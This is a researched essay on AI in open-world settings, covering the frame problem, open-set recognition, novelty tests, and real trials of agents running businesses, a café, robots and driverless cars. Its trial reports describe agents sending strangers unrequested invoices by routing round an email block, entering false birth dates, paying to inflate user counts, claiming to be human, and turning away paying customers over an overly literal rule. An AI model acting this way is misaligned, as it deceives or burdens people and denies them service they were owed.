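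A much stronger claim is that understanding itself needs physical experience. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a machine that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The dictionary defines each word using other Chinese words, so the learner can't connect the word for "horse" to an actual horse. Research on children gives this claim some support. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, the psychologist Gert Westermann says that children learn language so easily because they take an active role in "a rich social and physical world".

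That suggests a body helps children, but it doesn't show that every mind needs one. People blind from birth know that orange is more like red than like blue, which they can only have learned from language. Children whose muscles have always been too weak for them to walk usually develop normal intelligence, though they still see, hear and affect the people around them. Most leading models now also train on images, so Harnad's dictionary analogy no longer describes them very well.

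Being able to act and see what happens may matter more, because it's often impossible to tell a cause from a coincidence just by watching. Software agents can do this without a body. Astra, for example, pressed keys in an unfamiliar game to find out what they did. Even a little action can help a lot with physical skills. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then on only about 62 hours of robot data. Transformer reports that a robot using the model could move objects it had never seen before.

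### Another route or a missing ability?

Some of these differences may not prevent a system from reaching human-level ability. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* sets out the optimists' case. Models may be a million times less sample-efficient than people during training, but a company pays for that training once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions. The model's ability to learn within a session is what matters to users, and it has been improving.

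Training a model on far more examples than a person needs works where data is plentiful. A teenager in Florida needs 50 supervised hours of driving to qualify for a licence, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million miles, according to Transformer. Many of those miles were ordinary trips, though, and the teenager had already spent years learning to see and move. Waymo could collect the data because it has thousands of similar cars on public roads. Nobody can collect that much practice at repairing a machine that exists in only one factory. For that task, a model has to rely on its earlier training and a few examples, so sample efficiency becomes a limit.

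Lacking a body matters if AGI has to include physical work, but much less if AGI means only cognitive tasks. It also makes little difference whether a system's concept of objects is built in or learned from video, as long as the concept is reliable.

The difference in lasting learning is harder to dismiss. Employers often say that new staff take six months to become useful. Optimists propose putting a record of those six months into the model's context window. Six months is about 1,000 working hours, which at ordinary talking speed would be 9 million words, not counting anything on a screen. Context windows may well grow that large, but a model would still have to learn as much from the record as a person learns from doing the job.

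One of the experiments in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* suggests that a model may struggle to learn from written notes when the lessons are subtle. The model read companies' annual reports, year by year, and predicted whether each share price would rise over the next 30 days. Methods that stored their lessons as text got worse at predicting later years. The method that updated the model's weights but kept them close to their previous version improved from near 50% to about 62%. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which also changed the weights, got worse. An experienced analyst may have a feel for such reports that can't be written down, but changing a model's weights doesn't guarantee that it will acquire one.

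## What is the open-world problem?

The open-world problem is how an AI system can act well in an open world, where nobody can list in advance every situation, rule and goal it will meet. In a closed world these are fixed, so developers can, at least in principle, prepare the system for all of them, and its weakness at learning on the job would then matter little. When DARPA (2019), the US military's research agency, announced a programme on the problem, it contrasted the rigid rules of Go and chess with the changing weather and surprise attacks that soldiers face.

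### Opening a closed kitchen

Suppose a household robot clears the kitchen after dinner. In the closed version of this job, the kitchen contains 40 kinds of object, and each kind has a place. The robot has to put everything in its place and then stop. Its developers could test it on every object, and a robot that passed would need no further work.

Without the list of situations, the robot may find something that isn't one of the 40 kinds, such as a hearing aid a guest has left on a saucer. A robot that always picks the closest match might treat it as a scrap of food and throw it away. But the hearing aid at least looks unfamiliar, which gives the robot a chance to stop and ask.

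A change in the rules may be invisible. Suppose a child in the house develops a nut allergy, and the parents start separately washing anything that has touched peanut butter. The kitchen looks the same, but the robot's old routine is now dangerous.

Then someone says, "Make the kitchen nice for Grandma. She's staying all week." The robot has to work out what that means for this grandmother, who may want the heavy pans on a lower shelf or may hate it when people move things. Two sensible people could do different things, and no program could check which was right.

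Finally, an open-world task isn't guaranteed to have a clear end. A game of chess finishes with a result, but housework goes on, so the robot has to judge when it has done enough. A wooden board might split only after its thirtieth wash, with nothing to show the robot that washing caused the damage.

Openness is a matter of degree. A warehouse is more open than a chessboard but less open than a home. The ARC-AGI-3 games are open in one respect, because the player isn't told the rules or the goal, but ARC Prize describes both as closed-ended.

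### Small worlds and complete lists

In 1954, the statistician Leonard Savage set out what became the standard theory of decisions under uncertainty. In one of his examples, someone has broken five good eggs into a bowl and isn't sure about the sixth. Suppose each egg in the omelette is worth 1, washing an extra saucer subtracts 0.2, and there is a 10% chance that the sixth egg is rotten and would ruin the rest.

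| Choice | Value if the egg is good | Value if it is rotten | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | 6 | 0 | 5.4 |
| Break it into a saucer first | 5.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Throw it away | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The saucer is the best choice. The method works because the table has a column for everything that could matter, and Savage called such a simplified situation a small world. He thought it would be ridiculous to apply the theory to a whole life, which would mean choosing one plan in advance for every possible turn of events. If a guest turns out to be allergic to eggs, the table has no column for that, so the cook never gave it any probability, not even a low one.

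The best way to learn also depends on the size of the world. Leung's *Learning in a Small/Big World* calls a world small if it has far fewer possible states than the learner's memory can handle. In small worlds, the best way to learn is close to Bayesian learning, which updates the probability of every possibility as evidence arrives. In big worlds, habits that look like mistakes, such as judging by whatever comes to mind most easily, can be the best use of a limited memory.

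Computer scientists met the same difficulty in databases. In 1978 Raymond Reiter described the closed-world assumption, by which anything a database doesn't list as true counts as false. People read a railway timetable this way when they assume there is no train at 9.15 because none is listed. But the rule is only safe if the list is complete. A household robot following it would conclude that nobody in the house has allergies if its records listed none. In machine learning, *AI Autonomy* (2022) calls a world open if a system meets classes that were not in its training data.

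### The frame problem

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes noticed that a program that reasons by logic needs explicit rules for what each action leaves unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates this with a red object in a house and two rules, one for the effect of painting an object and one for the effect of moving it. If someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden, the program can prove that the object is in the garden but not that it is blue, because it has no rule that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. Programmers can add a rule, called a frame axiom, for each property that an action doesn't affect, but a program with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need almost 100,000 of them.

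A much shorter rule would be that things stay as they are unless there is evidence that they changed. This rule has endless exceptions, such as moving the object into a pot of paint, and classical logic can't express it because new facts never cancel old conclusions there. Researchers therefore developed logics in which they can. Early versions gave strange results. In the "Yale shooting problem" of 1987, someone loads a gun, waits and fires it at a victim. The logic allowed the gun to become unloaded during the wait and the victim to survive, because this required no more exceptions to the rule than the gun staying loaded and the victim dying. Later versions fixed this, and the technical problem is now more or less solved.

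Philosophers borrowed the name for the wider problem of how anyone picks out the few facts that matter from all the facts they know. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) describes a robot that has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls out the wagon that holds the battery, but the bomb is on the same wagon and comes out too. The designers build a second robot that works out the side effects of its plans. It has proved that the walls will stay the same colour and is starting a proof about the wagon's wheels when the bomb goes off. A third robot sorts side effects by relevance, and it is still listing the ones to ignore when the bomb goes off.

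People avoid this problem without noticing. Dennett points out that making a midnight sandwich depends on a huge number of facts, such as that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives. The main difficulty is working out which facts are relevant, not storing them or looking them up. A search engine can instantly find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin", but a person or program must first choose those words as worth searching for.

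The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that rules of relevance can't solve this. If the robot takes a cup from a cupboard to make tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is now bare. A programmer could write separate rules for each task, but the robot would then need rules for recognising which context it was in. Those rules would depend on a wider context, which the robot would also need rules to recognise, and so on without end. According to *Cognition in Context* (Wheeler, 2008), Dreyfus blamed the problem partly on the assumption that internal representations of the world guide intelligent behaviour.

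One reply is that people also overlook relevant facts, so a machine could stop searching early and still be as intelligent as we are. Jerry Fodor answered that this doesn't explain when to stop. He saw the problem as a fundamental barrier to explaining belief as computation. Some critics of AI now argue that no algorithm could cope with an open world.

### What have language models eased?

Leading language models of 2026 have little trouble inferring that the bomb in Dennett's story will move with the wagon and the battery. The story was probably in their training data, but they can make the same inference about a cat asleep on a sofa that someone is about to move.

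Language models manage this without rules of relevance. For each token, a transformer calculates how much every earlier token in the context window should influence it, and training adjusts the weights behind that calculation to improve prediction. The model doesn't have to consider and reject irrelevant facts one by one. Dreyfus's regress doesn't arise, because nobody writes rules for recognising contexts. This partly vindicates Dreyfus, because his regress was an argument against explicit rules, and learning succeeded where they had failed.

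Models have also made vague requests much easier to handle. If a user asks a model to make a kitchen nice for a grandmother, the reply will contain sensible suggestions and perhaps questions about her, because the model was trained on so much writing about grandmothers and kitchens.

But a model can only use information in its weights or its context window. If the parents discussed the nut allergy in another room, the robot's model can't take it into account. Even if the robot saved a note about the child's visit to the doctor, a search for notes about loading a dishwasher could easily miss it. The banana-and-mandolin problem has then moved from the model to the search that supplies its context. So language models have made it much easier to identify which of the available facts are relevant, but have helped much less with noticing that a fact is missing.

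### Labelling things far from the data

The hearing-aid problem has a more precise version in image recognition. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues, 2013) describes a classifier that learns to tell dogs from frogs and birds. It draws a boundary between the known groups and labels everything on the dogs' side "dog", including a raccoon. In open-set recognition, the classifier must also be able to label an image "unknown".

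They measure how open a recognition problem is with a formula:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes ÷ (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are the ones the system has to recognise. If a robot trains on 10 kinds of object and has to recognise those 10 and meets no others, openness is 1 − √(20/20) = 0. Openness rises to 29% if the robot meets 30 kinds in total, and to 86% if it meets 990. Nobody knows how many kinds of object a robot will meet in a real home, so openness can't be calculated there.

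Their second measure is open space risk. "Open space" is the region far from any training example, where the system has no good basis for a label:

open space risk = open space labelled as the target class ÷ all space labelled as the target class

Suppose the robot recognises mugs by height alone. The mugs in its training data are 8 to 12 cm tall and the glasses are 16 to 20 cm. An ordinary classifier puts the boundary halfway between the two groups, at 14 cm, and calls everything shorter a mug, including a hearing aid. Open space here means any height more than 1 cm from the nearest training example. The classifier labels heights from 0 to 14 cm "mug", and 8 cm of that range is open space (0 to 7 and 13 to 14), so the risk is 8/14, or 57%.

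Adding a second boundary at 7 cm cuts the risk to 1/7, or 14%, and the classifier now labels the hearing aid "unknown". Scheirer and colleagues' method also adds a second boundary to a standard classifier. Boundaries at 9 and 11 cm would remove the risk but reject some mugs in the training data. The method therefore minimises the open space risk plus a penalty for errors on the training data, and someone has to choose how much each counts.

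"Far" is much harder to define for pictures. Balestriero and colleagues found that new images almost always lie outside the hull of the training images, so a classifier that rejected everything outside it would reject nearly all of them. In practice, the distance depends on how a network represents images, and a network that was never trained to distinguish hearing aids from pasta shells may represent them almost identically. Later methods for deep networks estimate the probability that an image belongs to no known class, but they rely on the same representations.

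### Detecting, characterising and adapting

A system that recognises something as unknown still has to deal with it. *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* (Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of open-world learning. *Why Did the Chicken Cross the Road?* (Cohen, 2024) explains them with a driverless car that meets a chicken on a city street. A weak system detects that something unexpected has happened, a semi-strong one can also characterise it, and a strong one adapts in real time. Kejriwal and colleagues also want systems to be "antifragile", meaning that they get better at handling shocks by experiencing them, as an immune system does.

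DARPA's SAIL-ON programme tested these abilities from 2019 to 2023. According to *NovPhy* (2023), the programme defined a novelty as anything that violates the assumptions in an agent's model of the world, and sorted novelties into eight types. The chess examples come from *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025).

| Type of novelty | Example in chess |
|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns |
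| Agents | The opponent uses a new opening |
| Actions | The opponent takes longer over each move |
| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting squares |
| Interactions | Capturing a piece also removes the capturing player's piece |
| Environment | All pieces move forward one square every three turns |
| Goals | A player must capture one of each type of piece to win |
| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay |

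Ten teams built agents, and six separate teams designed the tests and kept the novelties secret. The tests used games such as Monopoly, Angry Birds and a version of Minecraft, as well as image recognition. Each trial began normally and changed without warning. The testers then compared the agent with a baseline, a strong conventional system that had no means of adapting. Their main measure of recovery was:

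novelty reaction performance = agent's score after the change ÷ baseline's score before it

If the baseline wins 80% of its games before the change and the agent wins 60% after it, the result is 60/80, or 0.75. A second measure compares the agent with the baseline after the change. If the baseline then wins 40%, the agent's share is 60/(60 + 40), or 0.6.

The results didn't fit the sequence of detecting, characterising and adapting. How well an agent coped did not depend directly on how accurately it detected the novelty, and characterising the novelty did not significantly help it adapt. Some agents that couldn't adapt still did well because their way of playing didn't depend on what had changed. Similarly, a robot that handles every unfamiliar object gently and puts it on a high shelf doesn't need to know that a hearing aid is new to it. Ted Senator, one of the people who reported these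 results, had led the programme, which makes them more credible.

In the Angry Birds tests, people still handled novelties better than the agents did. But all of this work predates the agents of 2026, and Holder and colleagues expected language models to help considerably.

Secret tests are a good defence against developers preparing for a benchmark, deliberately or not. But the agents' designers knew the eight types of novelty by the end, and the testers had to think of each novelty and program it. Holder and colleagues admit that true open-world tasks are those nobody has considered yet. Testers can instead give agents real tasks outside any simulator, although *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) warns that such tests are hard to repeat and don't produce a clear ranking of models.

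### A world bigger than the agent

SAIL-ON treated novelty as an interruption from which an agent could recover. In 2024 Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton proposed the big world hypothesis, which implies that the interruptions never stop. They argue that the world is so much bigger than any agent that the agent can't learn a complete solution, so it should keep adjusting an approximate one to its current situation.

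The single-weight model of flat prices shows how this can help. A weight fixed at 3, halfway between the right values for the two cities, is always 50,000 euros out on a 50-square-metre flat. If the model instead keeps training, on ten sales in one city and then ten in the other, it is 100,000 euros out on the first sale after each move, but the error halves with every sale, so the average is about 20,000. The overwriting that makes networks forget is useful here because one weight can't hold the right values for both cities.

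A second weight for the city would work even better, so the hypothesis doesn't conflict with scaling. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) even proposes that in a good simulation of a big world, extra capacity should keep improving an agent's performance, however much capacity it already has. The hypothesis does, however, count against freezing the weights.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that the world must be bigger than the agent, because the agent is part of it. The agent therefore can't store an accurate, detailed model of the whole world. In ordinary Bayesian reasoning, an agent starts with a list of possible worlds and rules some out, but an agent inside the world couldn't store a complete description of even one of them.

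Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) formalise this idea in *The World Is Bigger!* by treating the agent as a small program running inside a larger computation. One such computation is Conway's Game of Life, an endless grid in which each cell turns black or white depending on its eight neighbours. However large the agent is, it is still smaller than the grid. They give the agent a goal called interactivity, which is to seek out experience that it can predict only if it keeps learning. In practice, they measure how much lower its prediction error is than that of a copy that has stopped learning.

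In their experiments, deep non-linear networks struggled to sustain interactivity. Deep linear networks, which leave out the non-linear rule between layers, did better as they grew. This is surprising because linear networks can compute far less, but it fits Dohare and Sutton's finding that ordinary networks gradually lose the ability to learn. However, the test was artificial, and interactivity rewards learning for its own sake, so an agent that stops learning will naturally score badly. A robot could stop learning about plates and still wash them well. The hypothesis is most persuasive for things that keep changing, and whether those require new weights or only good notes is a separate question.

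Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. In NARS, the reasoning system Wang designed, each belief has a frequency and a confidence. The frequency is the share of the evidence that supports the belief. The confidence, in the simplest setting, is *n*/(*n* + 1) after *n* pieces of evidence. If four out of four mugs have survived the dishwasher, "mugs survive the dishwasher" has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.8. If a fifth mug cracks, the frequency falls to 0.8 and the confidence rises to 0.83. Confidence never reaches 1, so new evidence can always revise a belief.

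By this definition, a program with all the knowledge and time its task requires isn't showing intelligence, however well it performs. The definition singles out the ability needed in an open world, though it is odd when applied to an expert who answers instantly.

### Training on tasks that never run out

If nobody can list the tasks in advance, a program could keep inventing new ones for an agent to practise on, which is called open-ended training. The difficulty is choosing tasks the agent can learn from. A common solution uses regret, which is the best achievable score on a task minus the agent's score.

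| Task | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Impossible | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard but learnable | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Training on high-regret tasks therefore avoids both trivial and impossible ones. As the agent improves, its regret on old tasks falls, and the program moves on to harder ones. The program has to estimate regret, because nobody knows the best achievable score on a new task.

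In 2019, researchers at Uber built POET, an early system that evolved obstacle courses together with the simulated two-legged walkers that had to cross them. Walkers could move from one course to another. POET's walkers learned to cross some courses that walkers trained directly on them could not cross, so skills learned on earlier courses had helped them with later ones.

Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, extended the idea to games with an opponent. The method, MAESTRO, chooses levels and opponents together, because an opponent that is easy to beat on most levels may be very hard to beat on one. In a game of laser tag, it picked levels with more walls as training went on, and in a racing game it picked tracks with more sharp turns. The agents outperformed those from earlier methods on levels designed by people, including copies of Formula 1 circuits. Samvelyan also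 searched for situations in which a leading football-playing program did badly and found many that its strong play in ordinary matches had hidden, including some that involved the offside rule.

DeepMind tried this on a much larger scale in 2021 with XLand, a simulated 3D world that generates its own games, such as hide and seek or bringing a particular object to a particular place. After practising on about 700,000 different games, its agents earned at least some reward on every test game that a person could solve, though they didn't necessarily play well. In 2023, a successor called AdA learned unfamiliar XLand tasks within minutes, about as quickly as people did, with no change to its weights. This is strong evidence that practice on enough generated tasks can teach a network to learn new ones.

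All these generators work from a fixed set of parts. XLand can combine its shapes, colours and rules into a vast number of games, but none can include anything outside that set, such as a nut allergy. An agent trained there may become very good at working out new rules, but XLand's designers have already decided what kinds of things those rules can be about.

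## How do current systems perform in open environments?

On 5 December 2026, Andon Labs published the results of a trial in which three leading AI models thought up 15 businesses, looked for real customers, and lost money on every business. Andon Labs is a San Francisco company that tests agents by having them run real businesses. Unlike the designers of XLand, it couldn't decide in advance what the agents would encounter, because it didn't control the customers, suppliers or websites.

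### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours. Each business had a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take card payments, web hosting, a browser and email. The agents were not allowed to contact strangers to make sales, or to sell anything a customer could get by asking a chatbot. They had to deliver within 24 hours and offer easy refunds.

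The sales and losses in the table come from Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, and the revenue from Faisal's report.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Smallest loss | Largest loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $18 | $254 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $95 | $503 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $130 | $311 | $256 |

Astra ranked first by profit without selling anything. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. It also filed 21 requests for human help, although the businesses were supposed to run without it. All 15 businesses lost money, so ranking by profit rewarded this kind of caution.

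Fable made most of the sales. Its best-selling products were energy-code reports that builders need for permits, which brought in $316, and same-day funeral programmes, which brought in $338. But the funeral business had the largest loss, because it spent about $840 to earn that $338.

Every sale came through Google Ads. Fable turned 1.7% of clicks into purchases, while the typical rate for businesses run by people is about 4%. Fable's five businesses took in $698 and lost $1,013, so they must have spent about $1,711. If they had sold at the human rate for the same average price, they would have taken in about $1,642 and almost broken even. That fits Andon Labs' conclusion that the models can't yet run a profitable business but are getting close. These figures exclude computing costs, which Andon Labs did not publish.

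The trial had no human teams, which makes the losses hard to interpret. Few people could start a business with $1,000, approach nobody directly, and be in profit three days later. The 4% rate isn't a good comparison either, since it probably includes many businesses that had been open for years. With only five businesses per model, all launched in the weeks before Christmas, the ranking of the three models could easily change in a second trial.

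### Invoices for strangers

Andon Labs had good reason to ban unsolicited sales messages. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a similar trial without such a rule, in which the agents sent 2,797 emails in 72 hours. Each of the seven models had $300, an unlocked computer, a bank account and the instruction to make as much money as it could. None earned anything, apart from $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself.

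Grok collected about 780 email addresses from threads where people were looking for work, and advertised a CV-writing service to them so often that one recipient complained publicly. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 offered code audits. When its email providers blocked it, it used the payment company Stripe, which emails invoices directly to customers, to send 50 strangers invoices totaling $12,350. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was "a legitimate sales action". Bottleneck Labs stopped the run and cancelled the invoices.

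Most of the other agents did very little. Almost all of them spent most of their time asleep, meaning they told the harness to wait, and Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

The seven businesses attracted 11 genuine visitors in total. Even if each visitor had a 4% chance of buying, there would be no sales 64% of the time, so the lack of revenue is little evidence about the quality of what the agents were selling. The agents failed earlier, at finding customers. Bottleneck Labs also published its computing costs, about $2,800, nearly eight times what the agents spent on everything else. If the computing for Andon Labs' trial cost roughly as much per business, Fable was far from breaking even.

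### A café and a fridge

Andon Labs has also run a much longer trial, a café in Stockholm that opened in mid-April 2026. An AI agent called Mona hires the staff, orders the stock and deals with officials, while human baristas make the coffee. Futurism reports that Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised jobs on LinkedIn, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. No program from ten years ago could have handled this range of tasks.

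Running the café went less well. On some days Mona ordered too much bread, and on others it ordered too late and the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. According to an Associated Press report carried by PBS, the café's early sales were just over $5,700, and less than $5,000 remained of a budget of about $21,000, much of which went on setting up. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* reports that Google's Gemini lost $6,000 running the café before a GPT model replaced it.

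The change of model has not made the café profitable. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than 10 sales on most days, and that the agent's tokens often cost as much as the café takes in. Many cafés run by people also fail, but few could survive on so few sales.

The optimists' best case is Project Vend, an AI-run vending machine that Andon Labs installed in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the agent at first lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer and let Anthropic's staff talk it into steep discounts. Anthropic later added a second agent as chief executive to set sales targets and approve financial decisions. In June 2026 Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that after six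 months the business was doing so well that it became a bit boring, and that he now doubted humans could do much better.

Petersson had no human shopkeeper for comparison, and both better models and a better set-up contributed to the improvement. A vending machine in one office is also much simpler to run than a café. It has the same customers every day, needs no food permits and doesn't have to keep sandwiches in stock for lunch. Andon Labs has since put an agent called Luna in charge of a shop in San Francisco with two human employees and a lease of $7,500 a month.

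### Could the agents do it, or did something stop them?

Some of these failures would have happened to anyone, so one way to sort them is to ask whether a competent person with the same tools, permissions and time would have avoided them.

| Failure | Would a competent person have avoided it? | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove | Yes | Ability |
| Turning away customers the business could have served in time | Yes | Ability |
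| Choosing suppliers by whether they require a digital ID | Only in part | Permission |
| Being unable to pay because the bank's card service was broken | No | Tools |
| Making no profit within 77 hours | Probably not | Time |

*Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) describes mistakes made by Mona, an AI agent running a café. When the baristas said they couldn't cook eggs, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because the fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. A language model surely has the knowledge to see what's wrong with both ideas, but Mona didn't apply it. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed some of the café's odd orders on the agent losing track of purchases once they dropped out of its context window. That would be a case of missing long-term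 memory, although a simple stock list might have fixed it.

The agent, Mona, couldn't use BankID, the digital ID that Swedish companies and authorities use to identify people. tportal's *Kafićem u Stockholmu upravlja AI* reports that Mona signed a three-year electricity contract without comparing prices, because that supplier didn't ask for BankID. A person without BankID would also have had fewer suppliers to choose from, but would probably have compared them before signing for three years.

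An earlier trial ran into similar obstacles. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, the model had 24 hours to promote an existing iPhone app. Bot detectors kept it from posting on Reddit and Product Hunt, and login errors stopped it from buying adverts from Apple and Meta. When it tried to pay another company, the bank's card-issuing service was broken. These obstacles aren't evidence about what deep learning can do, and companies could remove them without changing any model. But the agent itself responded by paying $99.50 for testers to inflate the number of users. It also changed the app's price six times in 12 hours, and lost three hours because it failed to notice that Chrome had used up the computer's memory.

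A capable agent also has to judge which obstacles it should respect. Faisal reports that Gemini 4 Neon twice typed a made-up birth date into a sign-up form, which let it finish tasks that the other models passed to a human. Fable refused because it would be a false statement. Counting only completed tasks makes that refusal look like a lack of ability, though most employers would prefer it. Astra's caution was less defensible. It applied the 24-hour delivery rule so literally that it turned away paying customers, in one case over a Santa actor who was available in time.

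### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index avoids most of these problems by giving agents a clear brief and good tools. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers completed on Upwork, such as designing a ring, animating an advert or drawing a floor plan. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports a median price of $200 and a median working time of 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

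When the index came out in late 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the figures for July 2026, before GPT-6 Astra existed.

| Model | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

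Fable 5's 15.8% is 38 of 240 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1%, based on the 218 projects that evaluators had scored before the US government restricted access to the model.

The sixfold rise overstates how much the models themselves improved, because the harness gave agents much more help in July than at launch. In the newer tests, a second agent reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. Each project could take up to 24 hours, and the budget rose from $30 at launch to $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more.

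Scale Labs' analysis of the early failures suggests that the models failed mainly because they lacked skill. About 46% of failed projects were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had technical problems such as corrupt files (a project could have more than one fault). The models did no worse on projects that took people longer, although in coding, longer tasks tend to be harder for models. They also failed at some short jobs, such as transcribing music.

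The index leaves out projects that involve physical work, talking to the client or waiting to see whether the work succeeds. These are some of the most open parts of a freelancer's job. A graphic designer often finds out what a client wants by showing them a draft they reject, and agents never have to do this in the index's projects. The automation rate would probably be lower if they did.

### Robots in unfamiliar homes

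In April 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested π0.5, a model that controls robots, in three homes that were not in its training data. The model takes in camera images and an instruction, selects a next step such as "pick up the plate", and outputs the robot's movements. In these homes, it could put dishes in a sink, clothes in a laundry basket and a cover on a bed.

Only about 400 hours of the robot's training data came from mobile robots in homes, collected across around 100 homes. Over 97% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including other kinds of robot and pictures from the web. Versions trained on more homes did better in new ones, and a version trained on about 100 homes performed nearly as well as one that had practised in the test homes. This is good evidence that ordinary deep learning can generalise to new homes if the training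 data is varied enough. The chores were familiar, though, and the robot still had trouble with unusual drawer handles and sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly.

Its successor, π*0.6, came out that November. It used reinforcement learning to learn from its own attempts and from people's corrections, which more than doubled its speed on some of the hardest tasks. It made espresso for 13 hours, and it folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption. It handled laundry far better than the language models did in the simulated humanoid test, but it had trained for its tasks.

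Factories are more predictable than homes. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid running its Gemini Robotics 2.5 models had picked and packed car parts at Mercedes-Benz. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the robot did this on live production lines with a 96% success rate. If that is the rate per part, the robot would have a 13% chance of handling 50 parts in a row without a mistake, so someone would have to stay nearby. The result shows that such a robot can do useful work outside a laboratory, but it is weak evidence about open environments because the parts, their places and the goal were probably known in advance.

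### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have had the longest test of any AI system in an open environment. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have over the same distance in the same cities. These are Waymo's own figures, but crashes with serious injuries are hard to hide. There isn't enough data to compare deaths, because American drivers have only a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles.

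Waymo's cars handle many rare events by following general rules and requesting advice from people when the software is uncertain. This approach failed on 20 December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. The software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, but sometimes a car sends a request for a remote worker to confirm the situation. With so many lights out at once, there was a backlog of requests, and cars waited in junctions and blocked traffic until Waymo suspended the service. Remote help works well for events that are rare for each car, as long as they don't happen to all the cars on the same day.

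Known problems can also be hard to fix. In the autumn of 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded about 20 cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing a stopped school bus. Some happened after the company had updated its software to prevent them, whereas a human driver can usually follow the rule after being told it once.

Waymo simulates rare events as well as waiting for them to happen on the road. In February 2026 it described a world model, built on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that generates simulated scenes such as a tornado or an elephant on the road. Waymo can use these scenes to prepare its cars for events that almost no driver has seen, although a person or program still has to specify the events.

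Expanding to new cities has become easier for Waymo, but each one still requires preparation. The company first makes a detailed map, then tests the cars with a human specialist on board, then carries its own employees, and only then opens the service to the public. It has repeated this process in city after city with much the same software, so most of what the cars learned in Phoenix and San Francisco evidently transfers. A person who moves from Phoenix to Miami can drive there on the first day without a map, though probably less safely than they will later.

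### Do models know what they don't know?

An agent that recognises the limits of its knowledge can ask, search or stop. Artificial Analysis measures a simple form of this ability with AA-Omniscience, which lets models decline to answer factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The firm takes the questions that a model didn't answer correctly and calculates how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know.

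Artificial Analysis put this rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). It reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026).

Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100. The first has a guessing rate of 59%, so it gets about 24 of the other 40 wrong and declines 16, and 28% of the answers it gives are false. The second has a rate of 4%, so it gets about two wrong and declines 38, and fewer than 3% of its answers are false. The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows, so a model that declined every question would get the best possible score, 0%.

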